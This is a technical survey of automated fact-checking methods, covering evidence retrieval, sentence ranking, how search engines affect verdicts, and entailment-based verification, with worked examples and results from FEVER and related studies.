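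The typical failures come from relying on names. The claim "Homer Hickman wrote some historical fiction novels" misspells Homer Hickam, so the filter discards the right page. Checking "Alex Jones is apolitical" requires the page "Alex Jones (radio host)", which wasn't among the search results. The filter would also discard both pages needed for the claim about the county, because that claim contains neither "Los" nor "Angeles".

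The winning team in the competition handled titles like the one for Alex Jones differently. According to Bekoulis and colleagues, the team matched strings in the claim against page titles, accepted matches without a label, and used a neural network to choose among those with a label such as "(band)". Most systems from the next two years reused an existing page search and worked on the later steps.

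In 2023, DeHaven and Scott improved page retrieval in two ways. They built separate TF-IDF indexes for titles and page text, which forces the program to choose half of its pages by title alone, and they added a fuzzy title search that tolerates small differences in spelling. They then ranked the sentences on the retrieved pages and counted how often the top five included complete evidence. A single index for titles and text gave 84.5%, separate indexes gave 87.1%, and adding the fuzzy search raised this to 92.0%.

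Names also make better queries than whole claims do. For *WikiCheck*, a fact-checking service built on live Wikipedia, Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper (2021) ran about 100,000 searches with claims from FEVER. Searching with the whole claim returned an average of 62.8% of the claim's evidence pages in the first ten results, and raising the limit to fifty increased the average to only 64.9%. Searching separately for each name in the claim and keeping three results per name raised it to 87.9%, with only about six pages per claim.

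Part of this success comes from FEVER's rule that claims must name their subject. Claims from a chatbot's answer may describe a thing without naming it, such as "the most populous county", which leaves no title to look up.

### Searching by meaning

Dense retrieval can find passages that share no words with a claim, such as a passage about "civil disturbances" for a claim about "riots". It uses a neural network, the encoder, trained to turn texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The program encodes all the passages once and stores the results. It then encodes each incoming claim and finds the passages whose lists have the highest cosine similarity to the claim's list. DeHaven and Scott recommend neural retrieval where claims and sources use different vocabularies, after their own word-based search did poorly with scientific articles.

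Pavlíček and colleagues used an encoder that produces 768 numbers per passage. They chose a version whose supervised training data leave out FEVER, because an encoder trained on FEVER's claims might do better on the test than on new claims.

Searching by similarity of meaning doesn't solve the problem of the second page, though. Pavlíček and colleagues give the constructed claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", which needs three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the content word "France" with the claim, and isn't close to it in meaning unless one already knows that the founder was born in Alder. Likewise, an encoder must represent the riots and the county in a single list of numbers, and nothing in the claim connects them to Los Angeles. Programs can handle such claims by following links or by searching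 again with what the first search found.

Lexical and dense retrieval tend to miss different pages, so many systems use both. Their scores aren't comparable, since a cosine is never above 1 and a BM25 score can be much higher. Reciprocal-rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the positions in the two lists. For each page, it adds up

1 / (60 + rank)

over the lists that contain the page. Suppose that each search returns forty pages for the claim about the county, and that three of the pages have these invented ranks:

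| Page | Lexical rank | Dense rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles riots | 2 | 1 | 1/62 + 1/61 = 0.0325 |
| Los Angeles County | 30 | 5 | 1/90 + 1/65 = 0.0265 |
| King County, Washington | 1 | not in the list | 1/61 = 0.0164 |

King County comes first in the lexical list but ends up behind Los Angeles County, which neither search ranked first. This happens because the 60 in each denominator makes the difference between first and thirtieth place small compared with the benefit of being in both lists. Without it, King County would score 1 and Los Angeles County only 1/30 + 1/5, or 0.23. Pavlíček and colleagues count ranks from zero instead of one, which lowers every denominator by one and has little effect.

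They also cite research in which a weighted average of rescaled scores sometimes ordered the results better than this formula, though both usually found the same share of the relevant passages. That is a good reason to prefer this simpler formula for checking claims, since a passage only has to appear somewhere in the results.

The benefit of hybrid search is harder to establish. When Pavlíček and colleagues added a model that reorders the results, dense and hybrid retrieval led to equally accurate verdicts across all 293 claims, and lexical retrieval was one to four points less accurate. But the collections in that test held only the annotated evidence, about fifty passages for each of the two Wikipedia datasets, so almost any search would have found it. With the full collections, including 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, the hybrid version's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, depending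 on the dataset. The search found complete evidence less often, but on the Wikipedia datasets the lost accuracy was on claims labelled "not enough information", which have no evidence to find. Presumably, these claims were misjudged more often because a large collection contains more passages that look like evidence.

### From a Wikipedia copy to Google

FActScore uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), by Wei and colleagues, gets its evidence from Google. For each claim relevant to the user's question, a language model writes a query, reads the results, and writes another query based on them. In Metropolitansky and Larson's replication, SAFE runs five queries per claim and keeps the top three results from each, giving the verifier up to fifteen short extracts from web pages.

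A web search can find evidence about last week's events, minor companies and technical subjects that an old copy of Wikipedia lacks. A model that sees the first results can also adjust its next query. For example, it could learn from one search that the riots were in Los Angeles County, then search for the county's rank.

Searching with Google makes SAFE more expensive, gives it less control over its sources, and makes its results harder to repeat. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) compared several checkers that use Google and recorded their language-model costs. For 691 claims, SAFE cost $2.89 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, or about 0.4 cents per claim, and Zhuang's own system cost $0.58 with the same model. Those are small sums, and models have become much cheaper since, but SAFE also needs 160 Google queries for a biography that splits into 32 claims. Searching a local copy of Wikipedia has no query fee.

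The loss of control is more serious. With a Wikipedia copy, the researchers know which pages the program can draw on. A search engine may return a forum post, or a page that repeats the error being checked. It may also return another fact-checker's verdict, which makes a test too easy. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) describes a Bing result that was published a month after the claim and cited an article by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The study therefore allowed only pages older than the claim, and searches with this limit had few pages in common with searches without it. About a third of the pages also blocked the program from copying their text.

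Stricter filters can leave a claim with no evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excluded well-known American fact-checking sites, along with any extract containing words such as "debunk", and was left with no evidence for 667 claims. In Zhuang's system, a language model proposes a list of credible sites for each claim. In one example about a theme park in Singapore, it kept an official tourism site and dropped Reddit. Users can also add preferred sites, including Wikipedia, and so combine Google's search with a source they have chosen.

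### Same claims, different engines

A verdict that depends on search results might change with the search engine. Metropolitansky and Larson used both Google and Bing to test 49,791 claims for missing context, comparing the verdicts on each claim with and without added context. The Google setup followed SAFE, with five successive queries and three results for each, while the Bing setup used one query and three results. The verifier received the same instructions in both setups.

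| Extraction method | Claims without a context fault, Google (%) | Claims without a context fault, Bing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| DnD | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| SAFE | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| VeriScore | 78.3 | 79.3 |

The DnD method splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. The totals hardly differ between the Google and Bing setups, although the verifier had up to fifteen extracts in one and three in the other. VeriScore's total changes the most, enough that Claimify's lead over it was statistically significant with Google but not with Bing.

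The two setups could have produced similar totals while disagreeing on many individual claims. For Claimify, about 19% of the claims were faulty under each setup, so the setups could have disagreed on anywhere from none of the claims to almost 39% of them. The test also can't isolate the effect of the search engine, because the number of queries changed too. The design is reasonable for Metropolitansky and Larson's purpose, which was to find out whether their comparison of extraction methods would hold up under another kind of search.

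Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, come closer to changing only the search engine. Between January and March 2026, they submitted 12,165 factual yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs to Baidu, Sogou and the Chinese version of Bing. Three language models labelled each of the top ten results "yes", "no" or "uncertain" by majority vote. The researchers then simulated a user who reads down the results and accepts the first definite answer.

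| Search engine | Correct when there was an answer (%) | No answer (%) | Correct out of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 75.2 | 4.5 | 71.8 |
| Bing China | 74.5 | 7.8 | 68.7 |
| Sogou | 74.1 | 16.8 | 61.6 |

The engines were almost equally accurate when they led to an answer, but Sogou left nearly four times as many questions unanswered as Baidu. The correct answer was "yes" for 69% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would have come within a few points of Baidu's overall result. The simulated user was right more than 88% of the time when the correct answer was "yes", but only 32% to 45% of the time when it was "no". Liu and colleagues suggest that web pages are more likely to confirm a statement than contradict it. If so, a checker that relies on web search may be weakest on the false claims it is meant to catch.

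These questions concern the open web, not Wikipedia, and language models produced the correct answers and labelled the results. Those labels matched human judgement in 80% of a sample of 300 search outputs. That agreement is too low to separate engines whose accuracy differs by one point, but labelling errors can hardly explain a twelve-point gap in how often there was an answer.

Engines also differ in the sources they return. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) scored websites from 1 to 5 using published ratings of their factual reliability. Google returned slightly more reliable sites than Bing or DuckDuckGo. A result's position had no measurable relation to the reliability of its source, so taking only the top three results doesn't select better sources.

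### Query wording and empty searches

A program can get different evidence from the same engine by wording its query differently. One of Zhuang's examples is the claim, dated July 2023, that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors. A query that included the year found official figures of 93, while one without it found pages that gave 94, including one with a count from April 2024. A checker that used only the second query would probably have accepted the claim, although 94 was not correct until later.

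Quotation marks in a query can matter even more. When Metropolitansky and Larson used SAFE's instructions for writing queries, most of the queries contained quotation marks, which tell the search engine to return only pages with exactly those words. Many of these searches found nothing, so they removed the quotation marks.

That repair was important because their test counted a claim as "not supported" if none of its queries returned any results. This rule conveniently gives every claim a verdict, but it gives the same label to a claim that the evidence fails to support and to a true claim whose query had a stray pair of quotation marks, so readers can't tell the two apart from the final score alone.

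Liu and colleagues record "no decision" separately, at 4.5% of questions with Baidu and 16.8% with Sogou. A checker that counted every undecided question as "not supported" could report up to about 12 percentage points more unsupported claims with Sogou than with Baidu for the same text.

Retrieving more results only partly solves the problem. Zhuang tested different numbers of extracts per query on 100 claims. Retrieving more extracts captured a greater share of the known evidence, but verdict quality peaked at ten extracts and then declined as irrelevant material accumulated.

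### Searching again later

A query run with the same search program on a fixed copy of Wikipedia returns the same pages each time, but web search results can change. *Automated Query Generation for Evidence Collection from Web Search Engines* (2023) describes a dataset of 390 claims, each with a web page that settles it and the Bing query that led an annotator to that page. When the researchers repeated the queries, the results varied from one run to the next and did not always include the page.

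The effect on overall scores seems to be small. Zhuang cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, who repeated their searches after two months and found that only 30% of the web addresses overlapped, but the verdicts remained largely stable. Zhuang also repeated one of his own experiments after two months, and the accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. Popular facts are on many pages, so losing one page often makes no difference.

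But a stable average can hide changes in individual verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues ran one of their systems twice on identical evidence, with no new search. The verifier changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims, yet the number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each of the three datasets. A steady score is therefore reasonable grounds for comparing two language models on thousands of claims, but much weaker grounds for expecting a particular claim to get the same verdict next month. When a verdict changes, the search isn't necessarily the cause.

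Searching live Wikipedia reintroduces some of the same instability. In 2020, Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper had to leave out about 4.3% of FEVER's claims because they could no longer reach the evidence pages, only three years after FEVER's copy of Wikipedia was made.

Researchers can save web pages in advance and search the archive, which makes an experiment repeatable without limiting it to Wikipedia. But the archive has to contain the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues used archived pages for 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset whose annotators took their evidence from the web. The annotators had cited at least one web page for 99 of the claims. The archive held all the cited pages for 39 of those and none for 33.

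## How are sentences ranked, and why is the most similar one often not the evidence?

The pages a search returns can contain hundreds of sentences, and the verifier is often given only five. Many systems choose those five by their similarity to the claim, which takes little computation and often works. But a sentence can closely resemble a claim without showing whether it is true, and the sentence that refutes the claim may share almost no words with it.

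### Scoring a sentence against a claim

Thorne and colleagues ranked sentences the way they had ranked pages, by the cosine of TF-IDF weights, which count rare words for more than common ones. Take the claim "The Rodney King riots lasted two months" and two constructed sentences:

- *The Rodney King riots inspired two films.*
- *The riots ended after six days.*

Suppose that "Rodney" has a weight of 4, "riots" 3, "two" and "after" 1, "the" 0, and every other word 2. The squares of the claim's weights add up to 38, as do those of the sentence about films. For the sentence about the six days they add up to 22. Only shared words count in the numerator, so the two cosines are

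(4² + 2² + 3² + 1²) / (√38 × √38) = 30/38 = 0.79

3² / (√38 × √22) = 9/28.9 = 0.31

The sentence about films ranks much higher, although it is irrelevant to how long the riots lasted. The other sentence refutes the claim but shares only the word "riots" with it.

Learned embeddings can narrow this gap. An encoder trained on meaning may place "ended after six days" near "lasted two months", since both describe duration. But encoders have their own biases. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of short documents from Wikipedia text that differed in one respect at a time, with 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers they tested gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, repeated the name in the question, spelled it exactly as the question did, or had the relevant sentence at the start.

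They then combined these biases. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's title three times and mentioned its mixed reviews. The other named the publisher, Ubisoft, in the middle of unrelated text about a Nigerian town. In such pairs, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. This shows that a repeated name can outweigh the answer, but the figure doesn't measure how retrievers perform in ordinary searches, because real Wikipedia pages don't bury facts this way.

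An encoder represents each sentence without access to the claim, whereas a cross-encoder processes the two together, so it can compare each word of the claim with each word of the sentence. *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* (Soleimani, Monz and Worring, 2019) describes a cross-encoder trained from BERT, a language model released in 2018. It takes the claim and a candidate sentence as one input, and a final layer turns BERT's output into a probability p that the sentence is evidence. During training, the penalty is −log p for a sentence that annotators recorded as evidence and −log(1 − p) for any other. With natural logarithms, the penalty for an evidence sentence is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1.

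This training target differs from similarity because both supporting and refuting sentences count as evidence, so the model can learn that a sentence about six days bears on a claim about two months. DeHaven and Scott also tested a version that outputs probabilities for "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", and scores each sentence as 1 minus the probability of "not enough information". A sentence with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10 would score 0.90 and rank near the top because it refutes the claim.

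Cross-encoders are slower because a program has to run one again for each pair of claim and sentence, whereas it can store the embeddings of all its sentences in advance. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) cites a measurement in which a cross-encoder took at least 200 times as long as scoring from stored embeddings. Programs therefore use cross-encoders only on a short list of candidates.

### What the ranker learns from

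Training a cross-encoder requires examples of sentences that are not evidence. There are far too many to use them all, so only some are chosen, which is called negative sampling. Bekoulis and colleagues ran a large comparison of training methods for this step and found that sampling improved the ranking and reduced computation.

The model learns little from training examples that are easy to reject, such as sentences about an unrelated subject. But Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities*, found that training on the sentences most similar to the claim also worked badly. Most of these came from one or two pages, and the resulting model had lower recall than one trained on general web searches. For each piece of evidence, they instead took five sentences from the pages that held the evidence, five from other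 pages, and five that each came from a page not yet used. They then trained the model on whichever of these it wrongly scored highest.

Soleimani and colleagues also compared ways of training the ranker on the examples. A ranker can learn from sentences one at a time or from pairs, each with one piece of evidence (score e) and one other sentence (score n). One rule for pairs sets the penalty at max(0, 1 + n − e). If the evidence scores 2.0 and the other sentence 1.4, the penalty is 0.4, and it falls to zero once the evidence leads by at least 1. Training on pairs is closer to what ranking requires, since only the order matters, but it made almost no difference. Every version they tried had complete evidence among its top five sentences for about 88% of the claims that needed any.

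A simpler addition is to put the page title in front of every candidate sentence, as Soleimani and colleagues did, because some sentences refer to their subject only by a pronoun. In FEVER, the evidence for "Roman Atwood is a content creator" is a sentence that begins "He is best known for his vlogs" and never identifies him. Adding the title would also help with the riots example. "They ended after six days" shares no words with the claim about two months, so their cosine is zero, but the title "Los Angeles riots" would at least add the word "riots".

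### The top five, and the links in them

The limit of five sentences comes from FEVER's scoring rules, which ignore any evidence after the fifth sentence. Most claims need only one or two, so the rest are unnecessary. In Soleimani and colleagues' results, dropping sentences with low scores raised the share that were recorded evidence from about 25% to 38%, and lowered recall only from 88.25% to 88.00%. A score cut-off therefore removes many of the unnecessary sentences and loses little evidence, at least when the score comes from a ranker trained on evidence.

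The practice of keeping five sentences has spread beyond FEVER. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which tests ways to check scientific claims, gives language models the top five sentences and their relevance scores, although the models could read much more.

A fixed list is a problem for claims that need two pages, such as the one about the most populous county, because the first search often misses the second page. DeHaven and Scott's program therefore follows the links in the sentences it has already selected, scores the sentences on the linked pages against the claim, and chooses a new top five from both groups. It multiplies the score of each new sentence by the score of the sentence that led to it. If the sentence about the riots scores 0.9 and the one about the county scores 0.8, the county sentence's final score is 0.72. Without this discount,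 recall fell because new sentences sometimes pushed out evidence the program had already found.

Following links raised DeHaven and Scott's recall from 92.03% to 94.41%, but it can't help if the first sentence isn't on the list or has no link to the second page.

### From 44% to 94%

In 2018, Thorne and colleagues retrieved the pages with complete evidence for 55.30% of the claims that needed it. After they used TF-IDF to reduce those pages to five sentences, complete evidence remained for 44.22%. Later that year, the TU Darmstadt team reported a recall at five of 87.10% with a neural ranker. KGAT, a 2020 system, reached 94.37%, and DeHaven and Scott reached a barely higher 94.41% in 2023.

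The 44% and the later figures are not strictly comparable. Both require a complete set of evidence, but Thorne and colleagues used a development set half the size of the later one, and teams did not all calculate recall the same way. Soleimani and colleagues scored the Darmstadt system with the official code and got a recall of 85.81%.

The jump in 2018 also came more from finding better pages than from ranking sentences better. TF-IDF had kept complete evidence for 80% of the claims whose pages were found. The Darmstadt team found the pages for about 90% of claims, so TF-IDF would have kept complete evidence for about 72% of all claims if it had done equally well on those pages. By this rough estimate, better pages account for 28 points of the improvement and better ranking for about 15.

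### False claims name the wrong things

A single recall figure for all claims hides a difference between true and false ones. True claims usually name the same things as their evidence, while false claims often name something that the evidence against them never mentions. For example, FEVER includes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, and the evidence against it is about Hawaii.

Dong and colleagues give the example claim "Johnny Galecki only acted in NBC shows". The sentence that refutes it is on Galecki's page and lists his roles in *Roseanne*, on ABC, and *The Big Bang Theory*, on CBS. It doesn't contain "NBC", and it refers to Galecki as "He". Their standard ranker, a BERT cross-encoder, left this sentence out of its top five. Three of the five were about *The Tonight Show*, which NBC broadcasts, including one about the version starring Johnny Carson, who shares a first name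 with Galecki. The other two were about an NBC miniseries and a horror film.

To find out how common such distractions are, Dong and colleagues used Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, to look up the things named in FEVER's claims. Among the claims where they could check the link between two or more named things, 77% of the refuted claims and 58% of the supported ones had no direct relation recorded in Wikidata.

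They then tested the ranker on 6,666 refuted and 6,666 supported claims, always including the right pages among those supplied, so any failure was due to ranking. The ranker returned none of the recorded evidence for 330 refuted claims (5%) and 205 supported ones (3%). These misses are infrequent, but they are more common for false claims, which are the ones a checker is meant to catch.

For a harder test, Dong and colleagues made 1,102 false claims by replacing the second thing named in a true claim with something of the same kind. For example, a claim that the riots began in Los Angeles County could become a claim that they began in Cook County. The evidence stays the same but no longer mentions everything in the claim. Recall, which requires a complete set of evidence, was 0.919 on the original claims and 0.688 on the altered ones.

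| Ranker | Recall, original claims | Refuted claims missed | Supported claims missed | Recall, made-up false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all claims | 0.919 | 330 | 205 | 0.688 |
| Trained on refuted claims only | 0.864 | 271 | 808 | not reported |
| Trained on supported claims only | 0.914 | 542 | 99 | not reported |
| Both specialised models, results merged | 0.936 | 241 | 112 | 0.767 |
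| One model, with made-up false claims added to its training | 0.924 | 308 | 171 | 0.813 |

The model trained only on refuted claims missed fewer refutations than the standard ranker, even though it had no more refuted claims to learn from. This suggests that a shortage of refuted claims doesn't fully explain the standard ranker's misses, and that the two kinds of claim need to be ranked differently. A large overlap with the claim is a good sign when the claim is true, and a ranker trained mostly on true claims will come to rely on it. FEVER's training set has 80,035 supported claims and only 29,775 refuted ones.

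Both repairs brought the sentence about Galecki's roles into the top five, in fourth place. The gains on the made-up claims are partly an artefact, because the model with the best recall on them had trained on claims made the same way, always by replacing the second name. When Dong and colleagues read 100 of the made-up claims, they found 73 clearly false, 5 true, and 22 hard to judge, often because they made little sense. On FEVER's blind test, where the program also had to find the pages, the added training data raised recall only from 0.868 to 0.872. Their page search had the same weakness as the ranker: it failed on 147 refuted claims and 82 supported ones.

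*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) writes a negated version of the claim, retrieves evidence for both versions, merges the results, and ranks them by similarity to the original claim. This may find sentences that a search for the original claim alone would miss. It would probably help less with the Galecki claim, because "Johnny Galecki did not only act in NBC shows" still names NBC, and the final ranking again favours sentences that resemble the false claim.

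### Close to the claim but on the other side

Evidence that refutes a claim can also be very similar to it. Banerjee and Usbeck give the example of a claim that a town had 1,200 residents in 2010. A sentence giving the number as 1,400 contradicts the claim but differs from it in only one figure, so it may be more similar to the claim than a reworded sentence that agrees.

They argue that cosine similarity cannot express contradiction even in principle, because two sentences that are both close to a third are also close to each other. The original statement and its rewording both contradict the sentence containing 1,400. If a high cosine meant contradiction, both would be close to that sentence and therefore to each other, so they would wrongly count as contradicting each other.

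One study tested how often a score ranks a contradicting sentence above an agreeing one. It used pairs of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit that changed a fact. Both sentences in each pair were reworded as queries, so each query agreed with one sentence and contradicted the other. Plain cosine ranked the contradicting sentence higher for 1.2% of 3,932 queries, and SparseCL, an earlier method designed to find contradictions, did so for 12.1%. The study's own method reached 39.9%, mostly by detecting changed numbers. It ignores the size of the change, so it treats 1,250 and 9,000 as equally contradictory to 1,200.

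This is less serious than the Galecki problem for a checker that ranks sentences and then judges them. A contradicting sentence that is almost identical to the claim will probably be in the top five, even if an agreeing sentence comes first, and the verifier can assess both. It becomes a problem when a program treats the similarity score as a sign of agreement. *CaseFacts* (2026), a study of legal claims, found contradictory pairs concentrated at cosines of about 0.7 and above, and agreeing pairs at about 0.8 and above, so a cosine of 0.85 could mean either. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited evidence to say the opposite and found that two current dense retrievers hardly distinguished the edited versions from the originals. BM25, which only matches words, did substantially better.

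A minimum similarity score can still discard contradictions when two texts use different wording. In *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 84.2% of the contradictory pairs in a test set were similar enough to pass the filter, so almost one in six never reached the model that judges contradictions.

### Can similarity serve as the verdict?

Some systems skip the judgement and treat similarity itself as a measure of support. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests a method that does this to remove doubtful claims from a model's answers. For each retrieved document, the program multiplies the document's cosine similarity to the question by its cosine similarity to the claim. A document with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the claim gives a product of 0.72. The claim's score is the highest product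 among the documents, and the program deletes every claim whose score is below a cut-off.

Rehman and Yeh set the cut-off by conformal prediction, a statistical method for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit. They took 30 answers whose claims a language model had labelled as supported or not. For each answer, they found the lowest cut-off that would remove every unsupported claim. By the standard formula, a target of 90% means using the 28th of these 30 cut-offs in ascending order, and a target of 95% means using the highest.

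If a new answer comes from the same source as the 30, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to take any of 31 places in the order, so the chance that it is higher than all the others is 1 in 31, or about 3%. The guarantee is that at least 95% of filtered answers will contain no unsupported claim. It applies to answers on average, and only if new questions resemble the old ones and the labels are correct. An answer with no claims left counts as a success.

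The guarantee holds whatever the score measures. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, though the program would then have to delete almost all of the text to meet it. The guarantee therefore doesn't answer the objection that a sentence can be similar to a claim without supporting it. The amount of text the program keeps is a better test of whether the score is useful.

Rehman and Yeh tested the program on two language models and three sets of questions. At the 95% target, between 95.80% and 97.20% of answers had no unsupported claims, compared with between 55.60% and 76.03% without filtering. But the program kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and between 49% and 90% of the answers were left empty. The worst case was GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions from Google searches, where only 71.72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported.

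In that case the score seems to have barely measured support. As the target rose from 80% to 95%, the share of remaining claims that were supported fell from 87% to 82%, even though the remaining claims had the highest scores. This decline may be chance, because only about three answers in each test group of 30 still had any content at the 95% target. With the same model on trivia questions, the supported share rose from 90% to 97%, so similarity can carry some information about support.

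*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) used conformal prediction to set a cut-off on similarity scores that would catch about 95% of answers not supported by their source documents. The method flagged no good answers when the unsupported ones were made by swapping answers between questions, but to catch errors that ChatGPT had written, it had to flag every good answer too.

GPT-4o-mini, asked to read and judge the same kind of answers, flagged 7% of the good ones. It caught only 67% of the bad ones, but Sinha estimates that similarity scores set to catch the same share would still flag about 78% of good answers. A general-purpose cross-encoder did no better than the embeddings, flagging 99% of good answers. It was trained to rank search results by relevance, which is a different task from recognising support.

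In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select retrieved passages and improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets. They warn that conformal prediction's guarantee does not hold generally, because the retriever's setup can break the assumption that old and new examples are alike.

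*Exploring Semantic Filtering Heuristics For Efficient Claim Verification* (Upravitelev, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) tested fixed thresholds, which come without any guarantee. If the best match for a claim had a cosine similarity below 0.82, the program answered "not enough evidence" without consulting a language model. If the similarities of the top ten matches varied widely, it reported conflicting evidence. It answered "not enough evidence" eight times and was right once, and it reported conflicting evidence 26 times and was right twice. Five of the seven claims wrongly labelled "not enough evidence" were refuted. Chance would produce about the same share, since most claims in the dataset were false, but this is also the error we would expect from the Galecki example.

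### Sentences, paragraphs or pages?

Selecting individual sentences made sense for the verifiers of 2018. When Thorne and colleagues gave their verifier the full text of the five retrieved pages instead of five sentences, its label accuracy fell from 52.09% to 41.57%, even though the pages contained more of the evidence.

Current language models can read far longer texts than earlier ones, and several groups have stopped using single sentences as evidence. Drchal, Ullrich and colleagues (2023), in *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language*, search for whole Wikipedia paragraphs and skip sentence ranking, mainly because a sentence is often unclear without its context. Adding the page title only partly solves this. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", where a page title could identify the man or the company but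 not both. VeriTrail's program still selects individual sentences, but then gives the verifier the full source passage they came from.

Upravitelev and colleagues tested longer units by joining the sentences of archived web pages into groups of four and keeping the ten groups most similar to a question about the claim. This scored 0.572, compared with 0.452 for single sentences, on a measure that requires both a correct verdict and adequate evidence. It was also slightly faster, because there were fewer items to compare. Ten groups of four hold about four times as much text as ten sentences, so some of the gain may come from the amount of evidence rather than the grouping.

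Longer passages would help with the claim about Galecki. A search by name easily finds his page, and a verifier that processed the opening paragraph would be given the sentence that mentions ABC and CBS, even if that sentence scored poorly by itself. Longer passages help less with the claim about the most populous county, because the county's rank is on another page.

But long passages are harder to rank. An encoder must compress a whole paragraph into one list of numbers, and Fayyaz and colleagues' results suggest that a fact near the end will count for less. To avoid this, Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, rank passages of up to 2,048 characters, then give the language model each selected passage together with the ones before and after it. They chose cosine similarity over a cross-encoder because it was faster and they could reuse the embeddings.

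Their program also avoids selecting the same information repeatedly. It picks passages one at a time, and gives each remaining candidate the score

0.75 × (similarity to the claim) − 0.25 × (highest similarity to any passage already chosen)

A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the claim and 0.95 to a passage already chosen scores 0.44. A candidate with a similarity of 0.8 to the claim but only 0.4 to the chosen passages scores 0.50, so it is chosen first. Such a rule might have stopped three sentences about *The Tonight Show* from taking up most of the list for Galecki, though it wouldn't by itself favour the sentence about his roles.

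Few systems give the verifier whole documents. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), which checks the reports of AI research assistants, rejects that option as too expensive and too sensitive to irrelevant text. Its program cuts documents into chunks of 15 sentences, discards those with a low embedding similarity to the claim, reorders the rest with a second model, and keeps five. A person checking the verdict on a single claim may therefore have to read up to 75 sentences, compared with five in FEVER.

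## How does a system decide that evidence supports or refutes a claim?

Most verifiers treat this decision as a problem of textual entailment, also called natural language inference. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if someone who accepts the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. In a fact check, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Entailment gives the verdict "supported", contradiction gives "refuted", and anything else gives "not enough information".

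Entailment is looser than logical proof because it allows for common knowledge. "The riots ended after six days" contradicts "The Rodney King riots lasted two months" only if both sentences are about the same riots, which a verifier has to infer. Models learn to make such judgements from large collections of labelled sentence pairs. DeHaven and Scott, for example, took models already trained on MultiNLI, a standard collection, and trained them further on FEVER.

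"Refuted" and "not enough information" are easy to confuse, so Saeed and Razniewski instruct their verifier to answer "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 where the claim has 1850. If the evidence doesn't address the point, the verifier must answer "insufficient". They warn that without this rule a verifier tends to treat missing information as refutation, which inflates the number of claims judged false. *MiniCheck* avoids the problem by merging the two verdicts into "unsupported", as Song and colleagues did.

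### From several sentences to one verdict

A verifier usually receives several sentences but has to give one verdict. Soleimani and colleagues had a BERT model judge each of the top five sentences separately, then combined the results with a fixed rule. The verdict is "supported" if any sentence supports the claim, "refuted" if at least one refutes it and none supports it, and "not enough information" otherwise. The rule ignores how confident the model is about each sentence, so a claim with one supporting sentence and four refuting ones is still judged supported.

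DeHaven and Scott replaced the fixed rule with a trained one. For each sentence, their model outputs a probability for each of the three verdicts. A second program uses a series of small decision trees to combine these probabilities with the sentences' ranking scores. For five sentences, that makes 20 numbers. The program can learn, for instance, to give a confident refutation more weight than doubtful support.

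They also tried joining the five sentences into one text and judging it once. A mixed version does both, so the decision trees receive 24 numbers. The results below are for the same RoBERTa model on FEVER's blind test set.

| How the model judges the sentences | Label accuracy (%) | FEVER score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each sentence separately | 78.01 | 76.09 |
| All five together | 79.14 | 76.69 |
| Both | 79.39 | 76.89 |

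Replacing RoBERTa with the larger model DeBERTa raised the mixed version's FEVER score to 77.70%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the merging method.

These small differences are surprising, because judging sentences separately should fail on multi-hop claims, which can be settled only by combining sentences. For the claim about the most populous county, a correct verifier must answer "not enough information" for both the sentence about the riots and the sentence about the county's rank. The merging program can't determine from those two answers that the sentences together settle the claim.

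The single-sentence verifier probably gets many multi-hop claims right by accepting part of the evidence as proof. Only about 17% of FEVER's claims need several sentences, but if the verifier failed on all of them, it would have to label about 94% of the other 83% correctly to reach 78% overall. That is unlikely when the joined version reaches only 79% on everything. Training can encourage a verifier to accept partial evidence. In DeHaven and Scott's three-way sentence ranker, each evidence sentence carries its claim's label, even if the sentence settles only part of the claim. Such a verifier would probably also accept that the riots began in the *least* populous county.

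### Small verifiers and made-up documents

*MiniCheck* estimates that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic claims, so checking each claim against five passages takes 130 to 205 judgements. A small, cheap verifier is useful for that many judgements, but training one requires examples of subtle errors, which are expensive to collect by hand.

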